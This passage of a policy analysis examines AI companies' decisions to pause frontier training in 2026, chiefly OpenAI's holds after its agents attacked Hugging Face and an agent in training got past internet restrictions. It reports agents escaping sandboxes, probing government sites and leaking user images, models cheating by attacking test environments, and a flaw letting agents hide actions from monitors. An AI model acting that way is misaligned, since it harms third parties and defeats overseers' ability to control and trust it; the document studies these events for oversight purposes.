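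The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down on its own for a short time, which it had seemed unwilling to do. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's first filing to investors as ruling this out. The delay doesn't refute the collective-action argument, because Anthropic might be able to manage a six-week delay but not a year-long one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

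Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei's essay does so by calling for laws that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Such a law would apply to competitors too, and no company could amend it by itself.

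### Promises to halt development at other companies

Few companies have published a comparable promise about training. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found in the 12 documents would have scored 52%. One of the most common omissions was a capability threshold for pausing development, even though many of these companies had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep within limits.

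The scoring was strict, and some of the scorers had also worked on SaferAI's proposal, which treats numerical risk limits and rules for pausing as essential. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so they can't be used to tell whether a company would follow its policy. They also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. The earlier version, like OpenAI's and Meta's policies at the time, provided for halting development.

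## OpenAI's decision to hold back a training run in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It let the run go ahead at the end of the month. In September an AI agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October.

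These decisions were about reinforcement learning, so OpenAI already had pretrained models to test, but it was too late to change what those models had learned in pretraining.

### High and Critical capability

OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of ability has two capability thresholds. These are the ones for cybersecurity:

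| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Security controls during development; safeguards before release or large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal | Safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model |

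In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so under its framework it must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified them.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards. It may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

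OpenAI carries out most of this process shortly before a release. If its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous earlier, the company assesses a copy saved during development.

### From the July attack to the October restart

OpenAI disclosed in stages how it responded to its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had paused RL and held back a training run. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the restart on 1 September.

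| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers the attack on Hugging Face and moves to stop it |
| Late July | It begins a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | It announces that it can't rule out Critical capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | It says its largest planned RL run is still on hold |
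| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 20 September | An agent in training gets past the internet restrictions, and OpenAI stops that run |
| 25 September | It announces a pause covering all its most capable models |
| 1 October | It resumes training |

The largest run therefore appears to have gone ahead on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI said it was on hold. OpenAI's statements leave it unclear whether training had begun before the hold. On 18 August it described a "planned" run, which suggests that training had not begun, but on 1 September it said it had "restarted" a run that it had paused. If training had already begun, OpenAI interrupted the run rather than deciding to delay it before training. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

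Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the September pause at 11 days, counting from the incident to the restart. Most of the training was probably idle for less time, because OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and decided later to stop the others.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in the autumn, and by mid-November it had also released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

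### The conditions for restarting

While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and tests to see how the models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models acted as intended. This resembles the procedure that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. But OpenAI did not publish a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept the run on hold.

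OpenAI's security requirements were more specific. It required stronger barriers around any software that executes model-written code, and it designed its network so that no single failure would give a model internet access. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, it also required monitoring of all RL training and tests involving tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and refer anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

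OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a usable decision threshold because it specifies a trigger, a deadline and an action, although an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the first detection.

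In September OpenAI decided that it would resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its internet restrictions and attacking its own systems to look for other gaps. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The company barred internet access when it resumed training. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use.

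### What the delay cost

OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives a figure only for monitoring, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, and an RL run needs a lot of it because the model has to attempt each task before it can be rewarded.

Suppose a $100 million run spends 60% of its compute on these attempts and the rest on adjusting the weights. Monitoring all the attempts would add 20% of $60 million, which is $12 million, or 12% of the cost of the run. OpenAI says the percentage varies widely between kinds of work.

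The cost of the pauses is harder to estimate. OpenAI could use some of the idle chips for the smaller runs, so the pauses probably cost less than the full price of the chips for those weeks. The delay to Astra may have mattered more commercially, but the company has not said when it originally planned to release the model.

The restrictions affected customers too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own security weaknesses. The company also warned that its monitoring might stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security.

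### Threshold, incident or outside pressure

OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in RL to the attack on Hugging Face. The Critical threshold can't be the reason, because the pause began in late July and the Astra results that alarmed OpenAI came from tests in the few days before 7 August.

The threshold probably caused the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI reached its conclusion about the model on the evening of 6 August and announced the restrictions the next day. Astra had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required the slowdown, and that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing its own model because of cyber risk. However, OpenAI was already tightening security across its research, so it might have introduced some of the same controls anyway.

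OpenAI cites the attack, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its internal research as reasons for holding the largest run. The run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, and the framework calls for extra safeguards on any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. Without the attack, the company might have decided that its existing safeguards were good enough. The most plausible explanation is that the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to hold the run and the attack exposed what its safeguards lacked. A dated copy of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation would help settle this.

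The attack also exposed a weakness in the threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so even if OpenAI had applied the Critical rule perfectly, it would not have had to hold back the models that attacked Hugging Face.

An incident clearly caused the September pause, but a written assessment contributed to the decision. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had a safety case, a structured argument that the training was acceptably safe. The safety case relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident showed that the assumption about internet access was wrong, so the company no longer had a good argument for continuing. An assessment that lists its assumptions can therefore be useful even when its forecast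 fails, because staff can recognise when the case for training no longer holds.

Outside pressure is harder to measure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' behaviour on federal websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown.

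The US government does not seem to have ordered either pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily in August, and in September President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". The EU sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, six days after OpenAI disclosed the hold, so they cannot explain the hold or the earlier pause in July.

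Pressure may have influenced how widely OpenAI extended the September pause and how quickly it told the public. But OpenAI also had a technical reason to stop the other runs, because they might have had the same gap.

### OpenAI as its own judge

OpenAI tested Astra, chose the safeguards, decided they were sufficient and restarted the run. Its strongest published evidence about behaviour was a test based on the July attack. The company gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

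Evidence about misuse was less reassuring. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 would get at least one past the model's refusals 83% of the time. OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, so the actual risk is lower. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and neither it nor the September post gives a number for "sufficiently".

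AI Lab Watch identified this problem in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* when the 2025 version came out. It considered the new version clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because the framework didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, although it is unclear whether the incident involved the same run. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that it showed the August improvements were insufficient.

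Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review and published their findings in October. Reuters reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The findings matter for the held run because OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of its main safeguards when it restarted the run.

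Accounts also differ on who was assessing risks inside the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the slowdown would survive commercial pressure, pointing out that Anthropic had withdrawn a similar promise and that there was no outside referee. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic delayed one of its own training runs.

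### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model, but OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI can defend this because it had not yet established on 7 August that Astra was Critical, and by introducing stricter controls it was arguably specifying the safeguards that the framework called for. But its posts describe those controls without setting a measurable standard, so outsiders can't check whether they were strong enough to lift the halt.

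OpenAI had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. No newer version appears to have come out by early December. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a companion document explaining how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU, but the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and protecting against misuse after release.

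### The people and data it leaves out

OpenAI examined security and misbehaviour in depth but said little about the people at risk. By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Kahn reports that some of the agents had also leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Many of the people affected by such incidents may never have used the models involved, and the August and September posts do not mention asking such people what risks would be acceptable during training.

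The definition of severe harm contributes to this gap, because an attack that killed one patient at a small hospital would fall far below its threshold. OpenAI says it handles lesser harms through other safety measures, which have no comparable rule for stopping training.

The posts about the held run do not cover where the training data came from, whose information it contained or whether anyone had filtered out material on hacking. OpenAI would have had to assess most of this before pretraining.

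### A safety case for every large run

On 28 September, while training was paused, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI concedes that models' new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI. The company said it was working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

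This is close to what Belfield proposed in 2024, but Belfield wanted a regulator to judge the argument. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to support independent assessments and strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. If a rule requires a safety case only before "continuing" a training run, a company could start the run and write the safety case later, when stopping would be more expensive.
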